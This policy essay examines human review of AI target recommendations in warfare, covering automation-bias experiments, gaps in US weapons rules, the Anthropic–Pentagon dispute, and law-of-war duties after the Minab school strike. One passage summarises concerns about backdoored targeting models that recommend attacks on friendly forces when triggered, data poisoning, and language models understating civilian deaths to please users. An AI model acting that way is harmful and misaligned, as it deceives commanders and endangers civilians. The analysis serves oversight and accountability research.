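Participants were much more willing to change their minds in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which used a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Before starting, participants saw a reminder that mistakes could kill children. They then saw eight images in succession, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

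| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions on firing that went against the first answer after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

If a person is right 72% of the time, a robot that contradicts them at random is wrong in 72% of those cases, so participants would have done better to ignore it.

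Participants did not know this. The robot said it could make mistakes, but nobody told participants after each round who had been right. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85. Someone who is right 72% of the time and believes that a partner is independently right 80% of the time should switch to the partner's answer when the two disagree, because the partner then has a 61% chance of being right. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was competent. Holbrook and colleagues reply that participants should have been suspicious of a partner that disagreed half the time. That is fair, but people who doubted their own memory had reason to expect frequent disagreement.

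In the laboratory, participants who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to change it. Those who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who gave way. The robot's appearance had little effect. Participants reversed 68% of their answers with an animated humanoid and 65% with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box. The text box is closer to what an analyst sees.

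In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a command-and-control exercise. Each cadet then faced an invented war dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians' lives, and the assistant recommended the choice with the fewest total deaths. About 48% changed their answer, and the rate was almost the same for robot and human assistants. When the same assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. No cadets answered repeatedly without advice, so some might have changed their answers anyway. Still, the result gives no sign that months of working with a machine make people immune to its suggestions, even on a question with no correct answer to look up.

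### Danger, superiors and quotas

None of these participants faced real danger, so the experiments cannot show whether fear would make people more or less willing to accept a threat warning. It might make them more willing, as the crew of the Vincennes were when they accepted a false report from a colleague. It could also make them less willing, since Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose.

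The participants also made the final decision alone. In a headquarters, several other people may already have approved a target, so rejecting the machine's suggestion can mean contradicting a superior. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could also require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such procedures may rely too much on the algorithm without having any automation bias. Kahn and colleagues propose experiments with teams to study these effects.

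Participants lost nothing by rejecting a target, because the next picture appeared whether or not they approved it. By contrast, Israeli officers in the Gaza war and US staff preparing to attack Iran reportedly worked under pressure to produce more targets. Researchers could imitate this pressure by paying participants for each target they approve. Without such pressure, the experiments probably underestimate how often hurried staff approve wrong targets.

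Other features of the experiments make people perform worse than they would at work. Participants could not ask for a second image, call a colleague or look up the building. The advice in the aircraft test was no better than chance, and few armed forces would knowingly field such a system. The results are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how often an officer will accept a wrong target.

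### Rare targets

People often miss targets that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images and found that their performance became "disturbingly inaccurate" when tools were rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in a mock baggage search, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

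Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports a 30% miss rate in normal work, more than double the rate in the special session. Because the scans were identical, their difficulty cannot explain the gap.

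The effect can be even larger for extremely rare objects. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one. They miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. When targets are very common, people miss fewer of them but raise more false alarms.

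Some of the misses may be due to hasty keystrokes. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer. A military system could easily let reviewers reopen an alert they have just dismissed. This would not help a reviewer who never noticed the target, and it would come too late if a strike had already gone ahead.

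### Long watches and repeated false alarms

An operator watching live drone video may have only a few seconds to notice a vehicle before it disappears, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. In experiments on vigilance, or sustained attention to occasional signals, the signals are similarly brief, and people also detect them less often when they are rare.

Attention also tends to fade during a long watch, a problem John Hawley raised about Patriot crews. The advice experiments are too short to measure this, since the typical cadet finished in 12 minutes. Someone in the tenth hour of a shift would probably do worse than the participants did.

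Repeated false alarms cause a different problem, often called the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond more slowly or stop responding. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system after a failure. Shin Bet's agents likewise discounted the SIM card activations in October 2023 because earlier activations had not been followed by an attack. But at Port Shuaiba, soldiers still went to the bunkers when the third alarm sounded after a night of interruptions, perhaps because taking shelter was simple and a real missile could kill them.

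The advice experiments could not detect a cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms lead people to ignore later ones, because participants did not learn after each scored round whether the machine had been wrong. This may also be why they kept listening to it. Crews who scramble for a false alarm usually find out within minutes, but an analyst may never learn that a building on the target list was a home. People are therefore more likely to lose trust in defensive warnings, and can keep trusting target nominations that are unreliable.

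### How one habit produces both faults

The rare-target findings help explain why the same person might trust one system too much and ignore another. Reviewers come to expect whichever answer is usually right. If most alerts are false, they get used to dismissing them and are more likely to dismiss a real threat. If most are correct, they get used to approving them and can easily miss the rare wrong target. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that supports the second point. It found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

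A more accurate system can still reduce the number of mistakes that get through, but by less than its designers might expect. Suppose 200 of 1,000 alerts are wrong and reviewers overlook 10% of the wrong ones, so 20 get through. An improved system produces only 30 wrong alerts per 1,000. Three would get through if reviewers still overlooked 10%, but 12 would if they overlooked 40% because errors had become rare.

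Suppose reviewers have spent a week approving a list of targets that is 90% correct, and a commander then lowers the minimum score to obtain more targets. The new names will probably include more mistakes, but the reviewers may keep approving them at the old rate until they notice. Israeli intelligence reportedly lowered Lavender's minimum score on days when it lacked targets. Telling reviewers about each change, with a new estimate of how many names are wrong, would give them a reason to slow down.

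Besides habit, people are more likely to rely too much on a machine when they doubt their own judgment, when the task is hard, and when they know a little about AI but not much. They are more likely to neglect its advice when they feel sure of themselves or have seen the system fail. Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes incident as a case of algorithm aversion, stating that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The Navy's investigation does not support this, since Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type. The captain's adviser neglected Aegis's altitude reading because he trusted his crewmates, which is different from distrusting the machine.

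### Remedies that researchers have tried

Many attempts to reduce rare-target misses have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews these attempts and tests a method that works, inserting known targets among the real images. Research on advice has produced fewer tests, and none of the results below comes from real targeting.

| Remedy | Task | Result |
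|---|---|---|
| Make people wait before they can answer | Rare-target search | They still missed rare targets |
| Show searchers which areas they have not looked at | Rare-target search | No improvement |
| Record searchers on video | Rare-target search | Better detection overall, but rarity still caused misses |
| Have two people search | Rare-target search | Mixed results |
| Insert known targets and give feedback | Rare-target search | Fewer misses, if the inserted targets resemble the real ones |
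| Make people reason before they accept advice | Planning healthy meals | Less overreliance on AI |

Whether a pause helps may therefore depend on how people use it. Someone who has already decided that an image is empty can wait ten seconds without looking again. The meal-planning research that Holbrook and colleagues describe was meant to make people reason about the problem. They suggest that giving people time to deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request, might also help in decisions about lethal force, but they did not test either.

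Another common proposal is to have people make their own judgment before they see the machine's advice. Participants in both the aircraft test and the drone simulation did this, and those in the simulation still abandoned their first answer in most disagreements. A first judgment is not enough by itself, at least for people who are unsure of it. It may have reduced overreliance, but the effect can't be measured because no comparison group saw the advice first. A record of both answers would also show a commander how often the machine changes an analyst's mind.

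Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which explanations could increase misplaced trust if they were too simple or took too much effort to follow, especially among people who knew little about AI. Designs that prompted users to check the output independently worked better. For a proposed target, a link to a recent image would probably be more useful than a paragraph on why the software chose it, because the operator can use the image to see if the software is wrong.

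Becker and colleagues tested inserted targets with 102 students, who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real images contained a T. When they added 50 extra images with known answers and told students how they did on them, the students missed fewer of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The extra images apparently worked by making targets seem more common. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, people improved mainly on the kind that appeared more often in the extra images.

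Airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, then telling screeners as soon as they spot one. A targeting staff could occasionally receive nominations that supervisors know are wrong, such as a clinic still listed as a barracks. This would measure how many errors reviewers catch and might also help them catch more. The students' results suggest that tests with outdated building entries would do little to help reviewers notice that a phone had changed hands, so the tests would need to cover each common kind of error. The software would also have to remove every test nomination before it could reach a crew.

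According to its full title, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve detection over having two people screen each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in earlier baggage experiments, bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses but increased false alarms. For a reviewer whose job is to find mistaken nominations, a false alarm means holding up a lawful target, which is usually less harmful than approving a strike on a clinic. Rewards may also help reviewers, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned more than others. An army that praises officers only for the number of targets they approve gives them an incentive to approve nominations rather than look for mistakes.

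The evidence that training helps is promising but indirect, because the West Point cadets were not randomly assigned to their education. A stronger test would randomly assign half of a group of serving officers to a course on the system's known errors, then compare how often the two halves accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. If the test measured only how often officers accept wrong advice, a course that taught them to ignore the machine would appear to work.

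More thorough checking also has limits. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people with expertise in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI tended to go wrong and concentrate on those answers. The workshops were about how the task felt, so they do not establish which method catches more errors. A targeting staff could not responsibly skip the other cases, since a mistake there may kill people, but it could set a minimum check for every target and spend any extra time where errors are most likely, such as on old records and borrowed phones.

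## United States rules for AI that advises commanders

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons requires realistic testing, trained operators and displays that people can understand. These would help someone decide whether to believe a target nomination. But the policy exempts systems that are not weapons, including most software that only recommends targets.

Other rules apply indirectly to software that advises commanders, through targeting doctrine, the law of war and purchasing contracts. Many of these rules specify who must approve a strike, but fewer give that person better information, more time or more power to stop it.

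### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous weapons, the latter of which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It requires both to allow people to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent.

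Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior reviews. Neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks by engaging equipment rather than people. That exemption seems to fit Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes, although crews using both systems have shot down the wrong aircraft. Both would still have to meet the directive's other requirements, several of which would also help people who review AI target nominations:

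| Requirement for weapons | What it could give a reviewer if it covered advisory software |
|---|---|
| Realistic tests, with more after changes to the software | Error rates for the conditions in which staff use it |
| Data sources that staff can audit and explain | A way to see how old or weak the evidence is |
| Clear feedback on the system's status | Notice that a sensor or database is unavailable |
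| Clear procedures for switching functions off | Power to stop a faulty function, though not a strike |
| Certified training in what the system can and cannot do | A better sense of when to doubt it |

Before an autonomous weapon enters service, the senior officials must also verify that someone will monitor changes in its data inputs and surroundings. A similar duty for targeting software could have drawn attention to the ageing records behind the Minab strike, if it had covered the databases as well as the model.

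Realistic tests might show that a crew has too little time to think, but the directive sets no minimum time per target or number of reviewers. It also leaves "appropriate levels" undefined. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for repeating the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it, and the Arms Control Association noted the same omission. Some flexibility is sensible, because a missile crew with one minute cannot deliberate like staff who choose a building weeks ahead. But without a definition, it is hard to show that a commander has exercised too little judgment.

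### Why target recommendations fall outside the directive

Suppose the Air Force uses the same detection model in two places. Aboard an armed drone, the model marks vehicles for the operator. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes "cuing potential targets to operators", so the directive's rules on testing and training apply. In a headquarters, the model searches the same video, and staff send a vehicle's location to an aircraft in a separate order. The directive does not apply there because the software is not a weapon system, although the same mistake could lead to the same strike.

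It is less clear whether the directive covers the Maven Smart System, through which users can send orders to weapons. The directive uses a separate Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", and a lawyer might argue that software so closely tied to a launcher is part of the weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways read the directive as excluding advisory systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls Maven "a non-lethal application with lethal implications".

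Classifying Maven as a semi-autonomous weapon would subject it to the rules on testing and training, but it would not guarantee careful review. The definition requires only that an operator keep control over the decision to select targets, and an officer who clicks "accept" every few seconds still formally has that control.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*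 for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

The update could extend the testing rules to advisory software, but the memorandum gives little reason to expect it. Its main purpose is to speed up AI adoption, and it revoked some Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

### The proposal to close the gap

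Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose adding advisory systems to the directive. Besides old records and hurried reviewers, they worry that an enemy could corrupt a model's training data or feed it false sensor readings. Someone could also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but recommends attacks on friendly forces when a particular signal appears. A language model might understate expected civilian deaths to match what its users want to hear. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments with advanced models, but the proposal cites no military operation in which one occurred.

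The most demanding proposed change would require people to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. If staff spent five minutes on each of 1,000 targets in each of four phases, they would need about 333 hours, or nearly 17 hours for each of 20 reviewers. A commander who didn't add reviewers or time would have to shorten the checks, so staff would sign off more often without examining the targets more closely. The rule would work better with a limit on how many targets each person reviews per shift.

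They would also make one named person accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. That person would have a stronger motive to ask questions, but no additional information or time. If the person is a junior officer who cannot delay a strike, the rule could mainly determine who is blamed afterwards.

Detailed logs would help reviewers more. They could show which database an entry came from, when someone last checked it and who dismissed a warning. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to preserve readable reasoning, the text in which a language model works through a problem. This text helps only if it reflects how the model reached its answer, so they ask for "faithful" reasoning traces. An image detector produces no such text, so its users would need to see the picture.

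The remaining proposals include mandatory legal reviews of advisory systems, more research on protecting models against tampering, training in how the systems fail, and purchasing standards that require suppliers to declare where a system's output is hard to interpret. A legal review before the software enters service could keep an unsuitable system from reaching staff, but it would rarely help anyone judge whether a particular building is a valid target.

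### The argument that existing rules are enough

A Pentagon official said that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV.

There is a reasonable case against a special rule for AI that advises commanders. Targeting doctrine, legal advice and the law of war apply to a strike whether a program, a satellite analyst or an informant identified the target. A commander cannot escape responsibility by blaming the source. A special rule would also need a workable definition of the AI it covers, because staff use software for almost everything, including maps and searches. A broad definition could slow urgent work without making it safer.

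This settles who is responsible, but it does not ensure that the person can detect a mistake. Lawyers and commanders reportedly all accepted the outdated record for Minab, and target vetting remains optional. A model that mistakes lorries for launchers can repeat the error across a whole campaign, whereas an analyst's error affects only the targets that analyst handles. Commanders can judge an analyst they work with every day, but they need test results to know how a new version of a model performs.

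The public also cannot read the current version of the doctrine on which the argument depends. The Pentagon approved it in April 2026 without announcing it, and although it is not classified, the only public version dates from 2018. According to Bloomberg, the revision adds material on reducing civilian harm and a chapter on the future of targeting, which describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Bloomberg reports that, in the revision's account of current practice, a person initiates actions.

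Moving from a human in the loop to a human on the loop would reduce the reviewer's practical power, because a strike could proceed unless the reviewer intervened. The doctrine refers to "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but contains no such guidelines. The chapter describes a possible future, so it does not contradict the official's statement about today's systems.

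### Testing, training and records

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic trials of major weapons. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 46 people, about half the previous number. Even if a new directive covered advisory software, fewer independent specialists would be available to examine the software.

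Congress addressed AI models more directly in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026. Section 1533 provides for a team to develop a standard framework for assessing them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to fund more testing before that framework is ready. The tests would be most useful to reviewers if they included real staff working at a realistic pace, because reviewers cannot tell from a model's error rate how many of its errors people approve.

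Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. A standard document would describe the tests, the training data, known ways the system fails and suitable uses. If the document said that a detector performed badly in snow, an operator would have reason to double-check its detections on a snowy day. The document would have to reach that operator, and someone would have to revise it when the model changed.

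Training for users of advisory software depends mainly on the units and programs that adopt it. The directive requires the services to certify that weapon operators understand a system's limits, but this requirement does not cover an analyst using a separate targeting program. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose training commanders as well as operators, because a commander who expects the software to flag old records may see no need for another check.

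The Pentagon has stricter published rules for AI that writes software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI changes that affect safety or security. Developers must also record which models, versions and important datasets they used.

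A similar rule would suit target nominations. Staff would have to treat each one as unverified and record the model version, the source images and the person who checked them. With these records, US Central Command could tell whether it had used AI in a particular strike, which it has said it cannot do. Investigators could also compare AI nominations with human ones, and supervisors could see what kinds of errors reviewers miss.

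### Approval authority and civilian-harm staff

The March 2026 order to make Maven a program of record treats AI-enabled decision-making as "the cornerstone" of the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces, according to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

Permanent status brings Maven steadier funding and makes it harder to abandon. The funding could also help reviewers by paying for training, logging and repeated tests, but that depends on what officials require of the software. If officials judged the program by how quickly it passes targets to weapons, its managers would have little incentive to build a mandatory stop for expired records.

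A separate memorandum on counter-drone equipment, which Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, shows how rules can favour speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and that passive sensors and other non-weapon systems will not face extensive review. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation.

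Light review is sensible for a drone sensor like the one Port Shuaiba lacked, but it would be riskier for software that suggests buildings to bomb, even though neither system is a weapon.

The staff cuts described earlier also left Central Command with few people to look for civilians near its targets. In October 2026 the command held a symposium with technical experts and foreign allies on reducing civilian harm, The Straits Times reported. Such a meeting can spread useful methods, but to check the next day's targets, civilian-harm staff would need access to the target list and the authority to suspend an entry while they checked it.

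### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

With few binding rules for military AI, Anthropic, whose model Claude supplied Maven's language functions, tried to set limits by contract. It sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

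After talks failed, Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives most of the dates below. The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
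|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth publicly orders the designation |
| 4 March | The department formally notifies Anthropic |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in Washington and California |
| 26 March | A California judge rules for Anthropic |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation |
| 3 June | The Pentagon reaffirms it |
| 27 August | The California court strikes down the designation under one law |
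| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the designation under another law, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Berg (2026) reported in *Anthropic Slams Hegseth's Security Risk Label At DC Circ* that Anthropic called the security risk label retaliation for refusing to drop its limits. The company also pointed out that the department had called its products a risk while requiring it to keep providing Claude for up to six months.

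The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court accepted evidence of two problems. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had claimed that an operation under consideration would break its terms of use. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The court still found a risk, because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

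The two courts reached different results mainly because they applied different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, whereas the law in the Washington case refers to "any person". The Washington majority therefore did not require hostile intent, but the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required it.

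The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The California court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The majority in Washington concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

The case was still open in mid-November. The California court's permanent injunction blocks one designation, but the other, made under FASCSA, remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the FASCSA designation as an active requirement. Mondaq says contractors need not remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

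Anthropic's limits would have done little to help people who review targets. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not apply when a person approves each strike, so the military could have kept using Claude to sort and summarise possible targets. Hegseth issued his order one day before the war with Iran began, and US forces reportedly used Claude inside Maven during that war. A supplier could ask for more relevant terms, such as a link from every summary to its source images, or a record of how long each reviewer looked. After the September ruling, however, a company would risk exclusion if it insisted on terms that the Pentagon considered a constraint on operations.

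The Pentagon has a good argument that officials, not a company, should decide how the armed forces fight. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work. But if a supplier can't impose limits that it might have set, officials and Congress have more reason to write adequate rules themselves.

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on, according to Gokmen (2026), in *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise*. The requirement protects operators from sudden changes to software whose errors they have learned to recognise. It could also delay repairs to dangerous faults while suppliers wait for permission, so the rule needs a fast way to approve corrections.

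### What Congress has considered

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times). Their concern is consistent with the experiments, in which people who had the final say still accepted wrong advice. A hearing can put pressure on the Pentagon, but it does not change any reviewer's duties.

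Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a law requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence and a waiver for commanders. The proposal does not cover AI recommendations. Five seconds might be enough to cancel an obvious mistake, such as a missile heading for a friendly aircraft, but it is far too short to discover that a building has become a school. By comparison, the officer who described reviewing Lavender's names spent 20 seconds on each one.

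For planned strikes, a useful minimum would require specific checks as well as time. Congress could, for example, bar a strike on a fixed building until someone has compared a recent image with the target record and searched public sources. The time required would then depend on how long those checks take.

Defence bills for fiscal year 2027 address disclosure after a mistake. The House Armed Services Committee's bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final Minab report within 30 days of completion. The Senate's draft would seek to compel the release of that report and of other civilian-harm investigations. Negotiators were still working on a final text in mid-October, so neither provision was law.

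The House's 30-day deadline would not start until the department declared the report finished, which it had not yet done. A fixed calendar date would be harder to avoid. Giving the report to a committee would not make it public, and publication could help future reviewers by showing which warnings staff saw and why the earlier checks failed.

The Senate committee's bill would also authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and authority over operational testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reported in October that the House had no equivalent. Such a command could give testers better access to troops and equipment. But it would also put testing under the organisation responsible for getting the systems into use, which is a poor arrangement for finding faults unless someone outside the command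 can see the results.

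## International law and the rules of other states

Directive 3000.09 leaves out most advisory software, but the law of war applies to every attack, whatever tools helped to plan it. States must follow the treaties they have joined and also custom, which consists of practices that states follow because they accept them as law. The main treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the protocol's central targeting rules as custom that also binds US forces.

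Most international texts that address advisory AI are voluntary, including UN resolutions, summit declarations and alliance principles.

### The duties of an attacker

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A barracks can therefore lose that status when its use changes.

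Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The test depends on what the attacker expects. Just Security points out that an officer who believed the Minab school was an unoccupied military building could have expected few civilian deaths and found the strike proportionate.

The rules on precautions deal with how attackers form such beliefs. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and take constant care to spare civilians. Human Rights Watch's March 2026 statement *Iran* notes that attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

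The duty to cancel an attack may matter in the Minab case. According to Just Security, three missiles struck the compound in rapid succession, and the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. AP could not establish how many munitions hit the school. If operators saw what the first missile had done and could still stop the others, they had a duty to stop them. If they had programmed all three in advance and nobody was watching, investigators would need to ask why the plan left no chance to reassess.

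None of these rules sets a minimum review time or number of reviewers. If an officer spends 20 seconds on a name, as one Israeli officer described doing with Lavender, the legal question is what else he could reasonably have checked.

### What "feasible" means when the data are old

Feasible precautions are usually understood as those practicable in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military needs. Just Security accepts that this depends on the time and resources available, but argues that target data must at least be reasonably current. The school was a fixed building, and unclassified satellite images showed its conversion. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile a strike based on data many years old with doing "everything feasible".

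That argument does not rely on the warnings that CNN reported in July 2026. If commanders did bypass alerts telling them to re-verify old information, their position is weaker. They could otherwise say that they reasonably trusted a record that others had validated, but after an alert they knew that the record might be wrong and what kind of check it needed. A flag on the Minab entry itself would count against them more than a general notice covering every target in Iran.

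The commanders' best defence would be that they lacked time, but the United States chose when to start the war, and they could have left fixed buildings with expired records until later. They might reply that a delay would have given Iranian forces time to leave the base. Such military considerations count, but they more easily justify striking the base than striking a building that nobody had confirmed was still part of it.

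The reported motive of "expediency" therefore matters legally. If a launcher is about to fire, a commander may have no practicable way to check an old record first. But a commander who skips a practicable check to keep to a schedule has probably not met the duty to verify.

The protocol also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a school or another normally civilian object is not being used for military action. The presumption would have helped little in Minab if the staff thought the school was a naval building. An alert about old data gives staff a reason to investigate, but does not by itself suggest that the building is a school.

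Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, a Dutch institute for international law, argues that the duty to take precautions also applies to the people who set up the software. In *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), she explains that planners can choose which datasets a targeting platform uses, and that the platform can flag old data and prompt further checks. If AI was involved in Minab, she says, failing to configure these functions properly would itself violate the duty. CNN's sources described a different failure, in which commanders bypassed existing alerts.

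### Negligence, recklessness and war crimes

A state can violate the law of war without anyone committing a war crime. Just Security says the attack on the school violated the principle of distinction on its face, because the building was in fact civilian, and that the failure to verify the target was a separate violation. It adds that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful. Such a belief is harder to call reasonable if it was held despite a warning.

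Whether someone committed a war crime depends largely on their state of mind. A negligent person fails to notice a risk that a careful person would notice. A reckless person knows about a serious risk and takes it without good reason. A person who acts with intent means to attack civilians.

Lawyers disagree about how much is needed:

| Source | Mental state required | View of Minab |
|---|---|---|
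| Just Security | Intent and knowledge, under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court | An error based on old data "falls well short" |
| Human Rights Watch | Intent or recklessness | Not a "blameless mistake"; investigators should examine what those responsible knew |
| Asser Institute | Intent, knowledge or recklessness, which a gross failure to verify can help to prove | Hard to argue that staff neither intended the attack nor accepted the risk |

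Part of the disagreement is about which law to apply. The Rome Statute, which the United States has not joined, generally holds people criminally responsible only if they meant to cause a result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Additional Protocol I refers to "wilful" attacks. In the 2003 case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilful" covers recklessness but not negligence.

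Bo is right that a gross failure can be evidence of what someone knew. But her conclusion about Minab goes further than the published evidence. Several reviewers reportedly looked at the building and still classified it as military, which suggests that staff could honestly miss what seems obvious to outsiders.

Bo and Human Rights Watch wrote in March, before CNN reported the warnings. The warnings make recklessness more plausible, at least for a commander who read an alert and approved the strike anyway, though a commander who never saw one was at most negligent.

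Even if a commander knew of a risk, a court would have to decide how serious it was. Suppose a commander knows that 2% of buildings with expired records are now in civilian use. A commander who approves strikes on 400 of them should expect about eight to hit buildings in civilian use. A prosecutor would emphasise those eight strikes, and the defence the 2% risk for each building. Criminal cases usually concern a particular attack, which favours the defence.

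According to Just Security, it is also doubtful that senior officers could be convicted for failing to control their subordinates, because the Rome Statute requires that a commander knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The statute actually applies the "consciously disregarded" test to civilian superiors. For military commanders, it is enough that they should have known. This makes little difference if the strike was an honest mistake, because a superior can be responsible in this way only if subordinates committed a crime.

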